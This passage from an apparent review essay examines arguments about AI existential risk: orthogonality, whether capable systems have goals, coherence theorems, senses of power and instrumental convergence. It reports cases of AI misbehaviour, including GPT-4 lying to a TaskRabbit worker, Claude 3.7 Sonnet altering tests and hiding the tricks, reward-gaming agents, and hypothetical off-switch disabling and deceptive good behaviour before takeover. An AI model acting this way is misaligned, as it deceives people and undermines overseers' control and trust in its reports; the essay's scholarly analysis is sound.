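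Müller and Cannon then test each meaning in both premises. If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both, they find orthogonality doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life. A system that far exceeded people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same.

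If intelligence is instrumental throughout, loss of control becomes doubtful. The game-playing program AlphaZero is superhuman at chess and Go, but it is no threat because it processes nothing beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only because it can also reason about plugs, banks and people. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a dangerous system would need the general's kind of intelligence.

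Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the standard argument expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning would stop there. They conclude that there is no sound argument yet for existential risk from superintelligence, but add that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

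### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability that people have, but he denies that it would therefore change them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, asks us to imagine a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two, and its standard is the number of paperclips. If keeping its goal would lead to a billion paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, it would keep its goal even after examining the question thoroughly.

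Häggström allows for exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy the machine and its paperclips unless it adopted the new goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did, the machine would switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

He also finds an ambiguity in the claim that some thoughts are not "accessible" to the Go program. This could mean that the program can't consider them, which would be odd for a superintelligence. Or it could mean that the program never concludes that they are true, which may be because it is so intelligent, just as a clever system is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal, is false if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go". If "better" means "causes less suffering", the program may well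 agree with the claim but not care.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung reaches a similar conclusion. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no motive to act on them, because the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Dung replies that this is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. It would imply that a machine that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips had not made a sincere moral judgement, but it would not make the machine any less dangerous.

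A system can be capable of questioning its goal without tending to give it up. So both premises can use the same broad notion of intelligence, including moral reasoning. A system could exceed people at nearly every cognitive task, escape their control and still have a terrible goal. Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation therefore fails, at least against the claim that this combination is possible.

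Häggström's reply is weaker as a prediction. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow goal, and Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had that goal. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He also concedes that his reasoning mostly fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on. He doubts that such truths exist, and points out that they might not favour human survival even if they do.

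The assumption that an agent judges a change of goal by its current goal is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational, because the agent no longer has the goal when it stops pursuing it. A critic in an online discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she decides not to press it, she fails to take a necessary step towards something she still wants.

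The objection is convincing if Marian cares about how the wall ends up, but less so if she cares only while she has the goal. Which case an AI system resembles depends on how its developers built and trained it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality creates some bias towards preserving one's desires, even when those desires are random. But a system with conflicting goals might still revise one in light of another, as people do.

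Training might also link abilities to goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This objection bears on which goals we should expect, but it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which concerns which goals are possible. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. Dung notes that developers can train systems to excel at almost any simple reward, such as a video game score, but leaves open whether the same is true of the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

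### What a high score tells us about behaviour

Suppose a model scores 95% on a test of breaking into computer systems, and the testers have ruled out memorised answers. We can infer that it would usually succeed at similar tasks, under similar conditions, if it tried. How far we can generalise beyond that depends on how closely the test resembles the real world. We can also no longer rely on the model being unable to do such things.

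A model's success rate at breaking into computers when asked doesn't tell us how often it will do so unasked. Two models could each succeed in 90% of their attempts, but one might make an unprompted attempt in one task out of 10 and the other in one task out of 100,000. Over a million tasks, the first would break in 90,000 times and the second nine times.

The score is more informative about misuse, because a criminal who knows how to get round the model's refusals can make it attempt an attack. Even then, whether the attack succeeds may depend on money, access and other people's defences, which is partly why the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power.

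A high score for planning supports a prediction about power-seeking that depends on the system's goals. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which means would serve its goals. If a system has a goal that more computing power would help it achieve, then the better it plans, the more likely it is to notice this. But a planning test in which the testers supply the goal can't show whether the system has such a goal of its own.

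## Whether capable systems must have goals

Some critics accept that AI may become extremely capable but doubt that it will want anything. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. This matters because power is useful only to something that has a goal. Whether an AI has a goal depends partly on what we count as having one.

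### Three accounts of having a goal

On one account, a goal is an inner state that guides planning. The system represents how the world is and how it should be, predicts what its possible actions would lead to, and picks one that it expects to make the world as it should be. A simple thermostat doesn't have a goal in this sense because it doesn't predict anything. *The Road to Wanting*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a thermostat that keeps a house within a set range by turning on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will keep running the heater however hot the house gets. Researchers would have to examine a language model's internal computations to find out whether it has a goal in this sense.

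In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. This test doesn't require examining the system's internal workings.

Yudkowsky and Soares retell an old experiment with digger wasps that shows how such a prediction can fail. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and then comes out to fetch the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported repeating this forty times. Anyone who assumed that she wanted the cricket in the burrow would have expected her to change her method much sooner, so assuming that she follows a fixed script predicts her behavior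 better. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions, and assuming a goal predicts that behavior better. On Dennett's account, having goals is therefore a matter of degree.

A third account, from decision theory, is that a system has goals if it maximises expected utility for some utility function. This definition applies to everything unless we restrict the utility function, although it sounds like the most precise of the three.

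### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose an agent pays a dealer a penny to swap its apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It ends up with an apple again, three pennies poorer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses this example to make the same point Omohundro makes with his traveller, who circles between three cities.

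Suppose first that the agent cares only about which fruit and how much money it has, and that a penny is worth some positive amount of utility, c. If it accepted each swap as an improvement, then:

U(quince) − c > U(apple)

U(pear) − c > U(quince)

U(apple) − c > U(pear)

Adding these together and cancelling the fruit leaves −3c > 0, which is impossible. No utility function of this kind fits the agent.

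Now suppose that utility can depend on the whole history of choices. We give the agent 1 for each offer it accepts and 0 for each it refuses. The agent scores 3 by accepting all three offers. The other seven possible sequences of choices score 2 or less, so the agent has maximised its utility. An agent that refused every offer would also maximise its utility if we gave it 1 for each refusal and 0 for each acceptance. Even a stone on the dealer's table would be a utility maximiser if its utility function gave 1 for every moment it lay still.

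We can't use these functions to predict what the agent will do. If the dealer makes a fourth offer, a function that gives 1 for accepting it fits the first three choices, and so does one that gives 1 for refusing it. We can't tell which to use until we see what the agent does. AI Impacts attributes this objection to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who imagined an agent that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could rank that exact series of twitches above everything else, so it would count as a maximiser without having a goal in any ordinary sense.

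The theory rules out some behavior again once we restrict what the agent can value. If the agent cares only about its final fruit and money, and prefers more money to less, it won't accept all three swaps when it knows they are coming, because refusing them all leaves it with the same apple and three more pennies. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses a restriction of this sort, in which the agent values only the state of a small, fully predictable world at some final time.

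The prediction that an AI will gather resources because it maximises utility depends mostly on a substantive assumption about what the AI cares about. Anyone who makes this prediction has to explain why the AI would care about outcomes that resources help to bring about, rather than about twitching.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning but argues that a connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour remains. Everything maximises some utility function, but only some things are easier to understand when we describe them that way. Giving a stone a utility function doesn't help us predict what it will do, whereas knowing that a chess program will find winning moves tells us a lot about its games that we couldn't have calculated ourselves. This brings the utility account close to Dennett's intentional stance.

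### The coherence argument

A well-known argument says that advanced AI will have to maximise expected utility whether or not anyone designs it to. It starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
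- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

According to the argument, an agent that violates the axioms will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, as the fruit trader did. Such losses make a system less competent, so training or competition should remove the systems that suffer them, and those that remain will be expected utility maximisers.

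Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that the theorem contains nothing about losses. Showing that an agent that violates an axiom faces a guaranteed loss requires separate arguments, known as money pumps, which have their own assumptions. Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar, in which case it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this agent, because the egg and the album would need to have the same utility, and the agent would then have to prefer the egg with the dollar to the album.

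Someone could try to exploit the gap. The agent might choose the album over the egg with the dollar, then trade the album for the egg alone. It had no preference against either step, yet it ends up with an egg when it could have had an egg and a dollar. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent keeps the album because it has already turned down the egg with the dollar. The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, since it didn't prefer the egg to the album.

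Thornley shows that the policy defeats every money pump for completeness. The proof that it never requires the agent to act against its preferences assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can reason backwards from them. The most careful money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against this agent either. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the general claim more precisely and proves it false.

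After Thornley's agent turns down the egg with the dollar, it behaves as if it preferred the album to the egg, so it does start to resemble a maximiser. But it can go on indefinitely without a complete ranking of its options. Omohundro missed this possibility in his original argument. He ruled out circular preferences and inferred that the agent must have a complete ranking, but an agent can have gaps in its ranking without having circular preferences.

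Bales and colleagues note that Adam Bales has also challenged the link between avoiding manipulation and maximising expected utility. The continuity axiom is a weak point in that link. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest chance of a terrible outcome. This may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss, because the payment slightly reduces the agent's risk.

Competition also doesn't reliably remove agents that are open to guaranteed losses. Company boards often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, so in principle the fruit dealer could bankrupt it. Companies in fiercely competitive markets still vote this way, presumably because hardly anyone can exploit them like this, or because voting has other advantages.

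An AI system may be in a similar position. It loses nothing from trades that nobody offers, and even perfectly coherent preferences won't protect it from a fraudster who gives it false information. Calculating expected utilities over finely described outcomes also quickly becomes intractable, and developers could put the effort of making the system coherent into improving it in other ways. So we should expect at most a rough approximation to expected utility maximisation, mainly in situations where inconsistency causes large losses.

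AI Impacts defends the weaker conclusion that there is some pressure towards coherence, but its strength is unknown. For an agent to make its preferences consistent, it would have to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. This would probably make it more goal-directed as well as more consistent. A company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different priorities wastes effort, and it achieves more once it settles on one plan. A system that begins by caring about money or clicks is likely to get better at pursuing them, and unlikely to turn into Shah's twitching agent.

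But this pressure acts only on systems that already have preferences. We can use the coherence argument to predict how a system with goals might change as it becomes more capable, but not to determine whether a capable system must have goals.

### How training could produce wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a different argument, based on what training rewards. In the *Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. Soares had illustrated this kind of wanting in an earlier essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, with an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled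 itself with apples and plugged itself in.

The argument is that developers reward systems for succeeding at hard tasks, and such tasks are full of surprises that no memorised routine covers. A driver who knows the street map can plan a route between any two points, which a driver who has only learned "sharp left at the gas station" cannot do. Training on many difficult tasks should therefore favour systems that model the world, predict the results of their actions and search for actions that reach a target. From the outside, such a system looks as if it wants to reach the target. Yudkowsky and Soares think planning develops gradually, since even a little of it was useful to animals long before human intelligence evolved.

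Soares adds that the target need not be the one the developers had in mind. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it did so by giving them desires for good food, warmth and admiring friends. When people invented birth control, they showed that they had never been trying to have as many descendants as possible.

Barnett and colleagues complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The wasp and driver examples don't show what happens inside a language model, but the argument does imply a prediction that can be tested. If it is right, systems that get better at long, unpredictable tasks should also get better at sticking to a target when something blocks their way. Soares considers these two abilities almost the same thing, and the connection between them nearly a tautology.

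That closeness is also the argument's main weakness. In the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, someone identified only as Paul objects that a system may "want" X only in the sense that it proposes good, adaptable strategies for X when a user asks for them. It would do the same for Y if asked. People can then control what the system wants by changing the prompt, but arguments for catastrophe depend on people lacking that control. Paul accuses Soares of switching between two definitions of wanting, and the substitution test supports the charge. It is close to true by definition that systems that succeed at long tasks keep pursuing a target, but not that they will undermine our safety measures.

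Another commenter points out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing to stop a person from turning over the board. A defender of Soares replies that no one can write out a complete plan for a messy world in advance, so a system working there must keep revising its plan. But a user could ask at every step which action would now be best for X. The plan would then adapt to each surprise without the system needing a goal of its own.

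### Why people build agents anyway

Even if capable systems don't have to pursue goals, people may build ones that do because such systems are useful, an argument Bales and colleagues attribute to Carlsmith. Designers might deliberately add the structure a system needs to pursue goals, as they did with Auto-GPT, an early program that gave ChatGPT access to the internet and other tools. K. Eric Drexler disagrees, arguing that advanced AI without goals is both possible and desirable.

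Commercial demand has mostly favoured agents. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, reports that companies whose models acted a little lazy retrained them to push harder. Developing a new medical treatment takes a great deal of initiative, and it is hard to train a system to persevere at useful work without making it more persevering in general. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the same source, quotes a January 2025 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. In July 2025, two OpenAI researchers boasted that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself.

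In the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. That length has grown exponentially, and they argue that longer tasks require a system to take more initiative. In 2026, Pierucci and colleagues described agents in which the language model itself organises the task, so the prediction that developers would build systems to pursue goals was right.

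### A task's goal and a lasting goal

On Dennett's account, an agent that works on a program for four hours has a goal, since "it is trying to make the program run" predicts much of what it does. That goal may last only as long as the task. A system with a lasting goal would carry it from task to task and act on it even when not asked to.

Some famous stories about AI don't distinguish pursuing an assigned task from having goals that outlast it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling a television audience about GPT-4 and a captcha, one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The model couldn't solve it, so it turned to Taskrabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, and told a worker there that it had a vision impairment. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the case as a sign of initiative,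 and it does show a model lying to get round an obstacle. But the testers had given it the puzzle to solve, so the story is no evidence that GPT-4 had any goal once the test was over.

A better test is to change the situation so that a task's goal and a suspected lasting goal call for different behaviour. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment that did roughly this. Researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although it no longer needed them. Collecting shields could have been a goal or just a habit. To tell which, researchers would have to put obstacles between the system and the shields and see whether it found new ways to reach them.

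When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, wrote software, it sometimes made the tests pass by returning the expected answers directly or altering the tests, and users reported that it hid some of these tricks in other files. It did this in many separate tasks, against users' wishes, so changing the prompt doesn't always give people the control that Paul describes. But this tendency concerned how the model finished the job it was given, and doesn't show that it was working towards anything else.

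The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that almost all scenarios of AI domination tacitly assume that AI systems will be autonomous agents with unified goals, like people. The objection is strong against any argument that moves straight from "agents complete long tasks" to "agents have plans of their own". It is weaker against systems that people deliberately set up to run indefinitely. A company can put a language model in a loop, give it a memory and a standing instruction to increase profits, and let it act. Even if the model by itself has no lasting goal, the whole system has the goal the company gave it.

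Some of the behaviour in the power-seeking argument requires only a goal for the current task. Russell's coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch even if its only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee. But Bostrom's scenario, in which a system behaves well until people can no longer stop it, requires a goal that outlasts the tests, because a system with a goal only for its current task gains nothing from being trusted after that task ends.

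## What power means, and when its usefulness is true by definition

According to the power-seeking argument, power will help an AI system reach its goal, even if that goal lasts only as long as its current task. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, and that this is true "almost by definition". If he is right, we can easily establish that power is useful, but we may not learn much about danger from that.

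Writers on AI risk use "power" to mean at least four things: the ability to achieve one's own ends, more options, resources that serve almost any purpose, and control over other agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that few writers who make the argument discuss at any length which of these they mean. Their choice affects whether "power is useful" is true by definition and whether one agent's gain in power is another's loss.

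### The ability to get what one wants

Suppose power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without any drawbacks. Gallow observes that more power is then useful whatever your ends are, because it helps you achieve them and has no drawbacks to weigh against that benefit. This follows from the definition, so no discovery about AI could make it false.

Gallow objects that this makes the claim uninteresting, because birthday candles are useful in the same way if an agent can have them without sacrificing anything. The agent can ignore them until it wants them, and loses nothing if it never does. The same goes for the ability to dance the Macarena. Nobody would infer from this that superintelligent machines will by default spend their time dancing and waving candles, and the usefulness of power gained without sacrifice is no better reason to expect them to take over the world.

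We also can't tell what this kind of power looks like until we know what the agent wants. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) discuss a related kind, goal-robust power, which means being well placed to reach a goal even when things go wrong. If two people are taking the bus to the airport and only one can afford a taxi, that person has more goal-robust power, since a breakdown won't make them miss their flight. But money is little use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car gets people to work on time only if they can drive. Levinstein and Rushing think it is generally rational for an agent with a distant goal to seek goal-robust power, though it might instead gamble on a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success.

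An agent can become better able to achieve its ends without anyone losing. Thorstad notes that those ends might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. A system could even use its abilities to increase other people's power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective of this kind, based on a fair aggregate of power across the people the system interacts with.

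### More options

Carlsmith also suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and wonders whether "options-seeking" would be a less misleading term. On this definition, power is no longer useful by definition. Gallow points out that more options take longer to consider, so it can be rational to prefer a short list that someone else has put together. An agent with many more options than others may also attract resentment and competition.

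Even if choosing takes no time or effort and causes no resentment, whether extra options can leave an agent worse off depends on how it gets them. An agent that can already choose A or B is no worse off if it gains C, because it can ignore C. But if it gives up A and B for C, D and E, it has more options and may like all of them less than A. Most real choices are more like the exchange, since taking one path usually closes off others.

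The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a definition of this kind against the charge of triviality. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he defines power as the ability to influence how likely various outcomes are, regardless of what the agent wants. He admits that the basic results about such power are mathematically elementary, but argues that they still matter. They imply, for instance, that an agent may give something up or take a risk to reach a more powerful position. They also apply to survival, which keeps an agent's options open.

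### All-purpose resources

In a footnote, Carlsmith defines power as the type of thing that, in a given environment, "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". Under this definition, the claim that power helps with many goals means only that things that help with many goals help with many goals, which is true by definition.

The definition doesn't settle which things count as power. The claim that money, energy and computing power help with a great many goals is very plausible, but it is still a factual claim. Carlsmith treats it as empirical, along with the larger thesis that advanced AI systems with faulty objectives will tend to seek power. He imagines a system that could be an exception. It runs an electricity grid and plans cleverly to send all the electricity to one town, but never considers any plan that involves gaining more control.

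Some things we ordinarily call power are useful for fewer goals than one might think. The president of the United States can easily get a good meal and influence carbon emissions, but the job would hinder anyone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid reporters. Levinstein and Rushing expect that nearly everyone would accept $10 million if it were easy to get, but that many people would make an effort to avoid becoming president.

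One agent's gain in resources is sometimes another's loss, as in theft, but a company that invents a better way of mining may leave everyone with more metal. An agent may also take things it has no use for, to keep them from an opponent. In an experiment Carlsmith describes, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to use ramps to get into the hiders' room, and the hiders then learned to grab the ramps first and lock them away, although they got no direct reward for touching them.

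### Control over other agents

The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, from "power-over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), he argues that claims that power is useful for many goals are basically claims about power-to. Levinstein and Rushing use a broader notion of control, which covers anything valuable to humanity, including people's labour and decisions, and they consider it the kind of power that matters most for existential risk. Controlling all the iron on Earth would count, but controlling one of Jupiter's moons wouldn't.

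The claim that controlling people is useful is substantive, not true by definition. Bales gives two reasons why an AI system might benefit from it. People could work for the system, and if it left them alone, they might switch it off or build a competitor. But a very weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one might do all the work better itself and face no threat from them. These reasons apply only to systems in between, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, and there may never be a system in it.

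Even a system in that zone might do better to trade with people than to use force. People would probably retaliate against an attack, with help from any AI systems they still controlled, but they might happily work for a system that paid them.

Control over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and which positions they play, with their consent and for their benefit. Power over people disempowers them only when it is illegitimate, for example because its holder can ignore the interests of those subject to it.

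### A quart of milk

Gallow imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. More power could mean quite different things for this system.

| Sense of power | What the system might gain | Does it help with the delivery? | Does anyone lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to achieve its own ends | A surer way to bring the milk quickly, at no cost | Yes, by definition | No |
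| More options | Six stores to choose from instead of one | Only if choosing doesn't take long | No |
| All-purpose resources | Money | Enough for a taxi would help, but a fortune would take too long to earn | Perhaps, if someone else needed the taxi |
| Control over other agents | Command of the city's traffic lights | Only if it saves more time than it takes to get | Yes, the other drivers |

Suppose an AI system's goal is to get you milk as quickly as possible. If power means the ability to achieve one's own ends, a system with unlimited power would bring the milk very quickly and endanger nobody. Control of the traffic lights would threaten other people, but we would need an argument that it is worth having. If the trip takes 10 minutes, and the system could cut it to eight by first spending three hours breaking into the traffic control computers, doing so would make you wait three hours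 and eight minutes. Gallow concludes that it would be irrational for a system with this goal to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because you would only wait longer.

The calculation changes if the goal is to make such deliveries quickly every day for years. If it saved two minutes a trip, the system would recover the three hours after 90 deliveries, as long as nobody noticed the break-in and stopped it. Whether control is useful therefore depends on how ambitious the goal is, how long it lasts, and how people would respond.

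An argument that moves from the truism to the threat uses "power" in two senses. In a simple version that Bales reconstructs, AI systems will gain power, one party's gain in power is always another's loss, and so people will lose power. The first premise is plausible if "power" means power-to, and the second if it means illegitimate power-over, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and gain much more power-to, but the patients who recover gain power-to as well.

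### When power becomes a contest

Tarsney uses a pizza order to show that even complete power need not come at anyone's expense. The people ordering together all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them could therefore get any pizza with certainty, so in Tarsney's sense they all have absolute power over the order at the same time.

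Suppose one of them wants anchovies, another hates them, and neither will give way. The first can be sure of getting anchovies only if the second can't stop it. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, though he leaves others to work out the exact conditions.

Most of us would probably defer to an AI system about the best route for a milk van, but not about who commands the police. So we can infer that people will lose power because an AI system gains it only if we also assume that the system pursues an outcome people don't want and that they won't defer to it. If both assumptions are true and the system can still bring about almost any outcome, people have already lost the power to stop it.

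### Three kinds of disempowerment

Bales describes three ways in which AI systems could disempower humanity. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to do the things that build good lives, such as finding food and shelter and forming relationships. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and it is the main concern of most writing about AI takeover.

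Bales mostly sets aside how bad each of these would be. Carlsmith, who follows the philosopher Toby Ord, counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the ways in which human civilisation could realistically develop. Domination can be much less bad than that. In Bales's view, an AI system that grew rich and employed people purely for its own purposes would dominate them even if they benefited.

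Incapacitation would clearly be a catastrophe if it were permanent and affected nearly everyone. A system could cause it without controlling people, by taking most of the world's land and energy and leaving them without the means to live. Bales thinks this is much more likely if some systems have goals that cover long periods and large scales, so that more resources always help. A trading system has such a goal if it is meant to make as much money as possible, without limit, but not if it only has to advise on one trade within the next minute.

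Disenfranchisement is harder to judge. Bales imagines a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. People would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy, but their lives could be excellent. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on how much the rest of the galaxy matters and what the AI systems do with it.

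Carlsmith counts the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, but accepts that someone optimistic about what AI systems would do with the future could disagree. He also thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, as long as people choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing.

### The sense a risk argument needs

An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe needs a definition of power under which humanity loses when an AI system gains power. The best candidate is enough control over people, or over the resources they depend on, to leave them unable to decide their own future. This definition doesn't mention usefulness, so the claim that such control would help an AI system achieve its goals could turn out to be false. Someone could also accept the claim without already believing that a catastrophe is likely.

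In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung uses a premise of this kind, that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. To support it, one would have to show that many of those goals are far-reaching, that people would stand in the way, and that overpowering them would work better than trading with them.

Levinstein and Rushing doubt that we can tell whether an AI system would seek power without knowing its goals. They imagine a system that wants to calculate digits of pi and needs a reliable supply of computer chips. It could try to seize the chip factories, but it might find it safer to help maintain an economy that can keep producing and improving chips after a disaster. They still estimate about a 25% chance that an advanced AI system would pursue power in a way that poses an existential threat.

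## From "power would be useful" to "power will be sought"

Control over people might help an AI system reach its goals even if the system never tries to get it. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence moves from what is useful to what agents will do, so Thorstad splits it into two claims. He adds a stronger one that an argument for catastrophe needs:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
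- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Several later writers, including Dung and Bales et al., define instrumental convergence as little more than Goal Realization. Their definitions cover what is useful for achieving goals, but not what agents do.

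### Why wanting the money doesn't lead to robbing the bank

Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, though money would help him with many of his goals. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and he wouldn't give these up for a large sum. Unlike Goal Realization, which is about goals, Goal Pursuit is about agents, who usually have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the rest for one.

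He does pursue some money, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people seek great wealth in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because they would fail and partly because most people don't find ruling the world appealing. So evidence that AI agents often acquire a little extra money or computing power would support Goal Pursuit, but Catastrophic Goal Pursuit could still be false.

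An agent with a single goal may also decline to pursue something useful. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. Whether pursuing something is rational depends on the costs, the chance of success, the consequences of failure and the agent's other options.

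People often say that a superintelligent system "will be incentivised" to gain resources. This could mean that the system would benefit from having them, or that it would be rational for the system to try to get them. Gallow complains that people establish the easier claim about benefit and then draw conclusions that require the claim that trying would be rational.

A defender might reply that getting resources would have very few downsides for a superintelligent system. According to Gallow, this assumes something about the system's desires, because a downside is something an agent doesn't want. Gallow is only partly right, because a better planner usually needs less time to get the same amount of computing power and is less likely to fail, whatever it wants. But how much it minds the delay, or the lies it has to tell, depends on its desires.

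Some defenders of instrumental convergence accept part of this criticism. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an AI system as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goals, so its argument doesn't depend on how likely different goals are. The paper still concedes that if we know the direction of an incentive but not its size, we can't predict what the system will do.

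### How misaligned a system would have to be

A common argument moves from the usefulness of power to catastrophe by adding that developers will deploy misaligned agents. Thorstad argues that the misalignment would have to be severe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but few of us would fear it. A severely misaligned system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that harm. For example, a system that assigned −1,000 to disempowering humanity and 1 to each paperclip would accept the trade for 1,001 paperclips.

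Russell imagines a system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so it can run more trials. Real examples are milder. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

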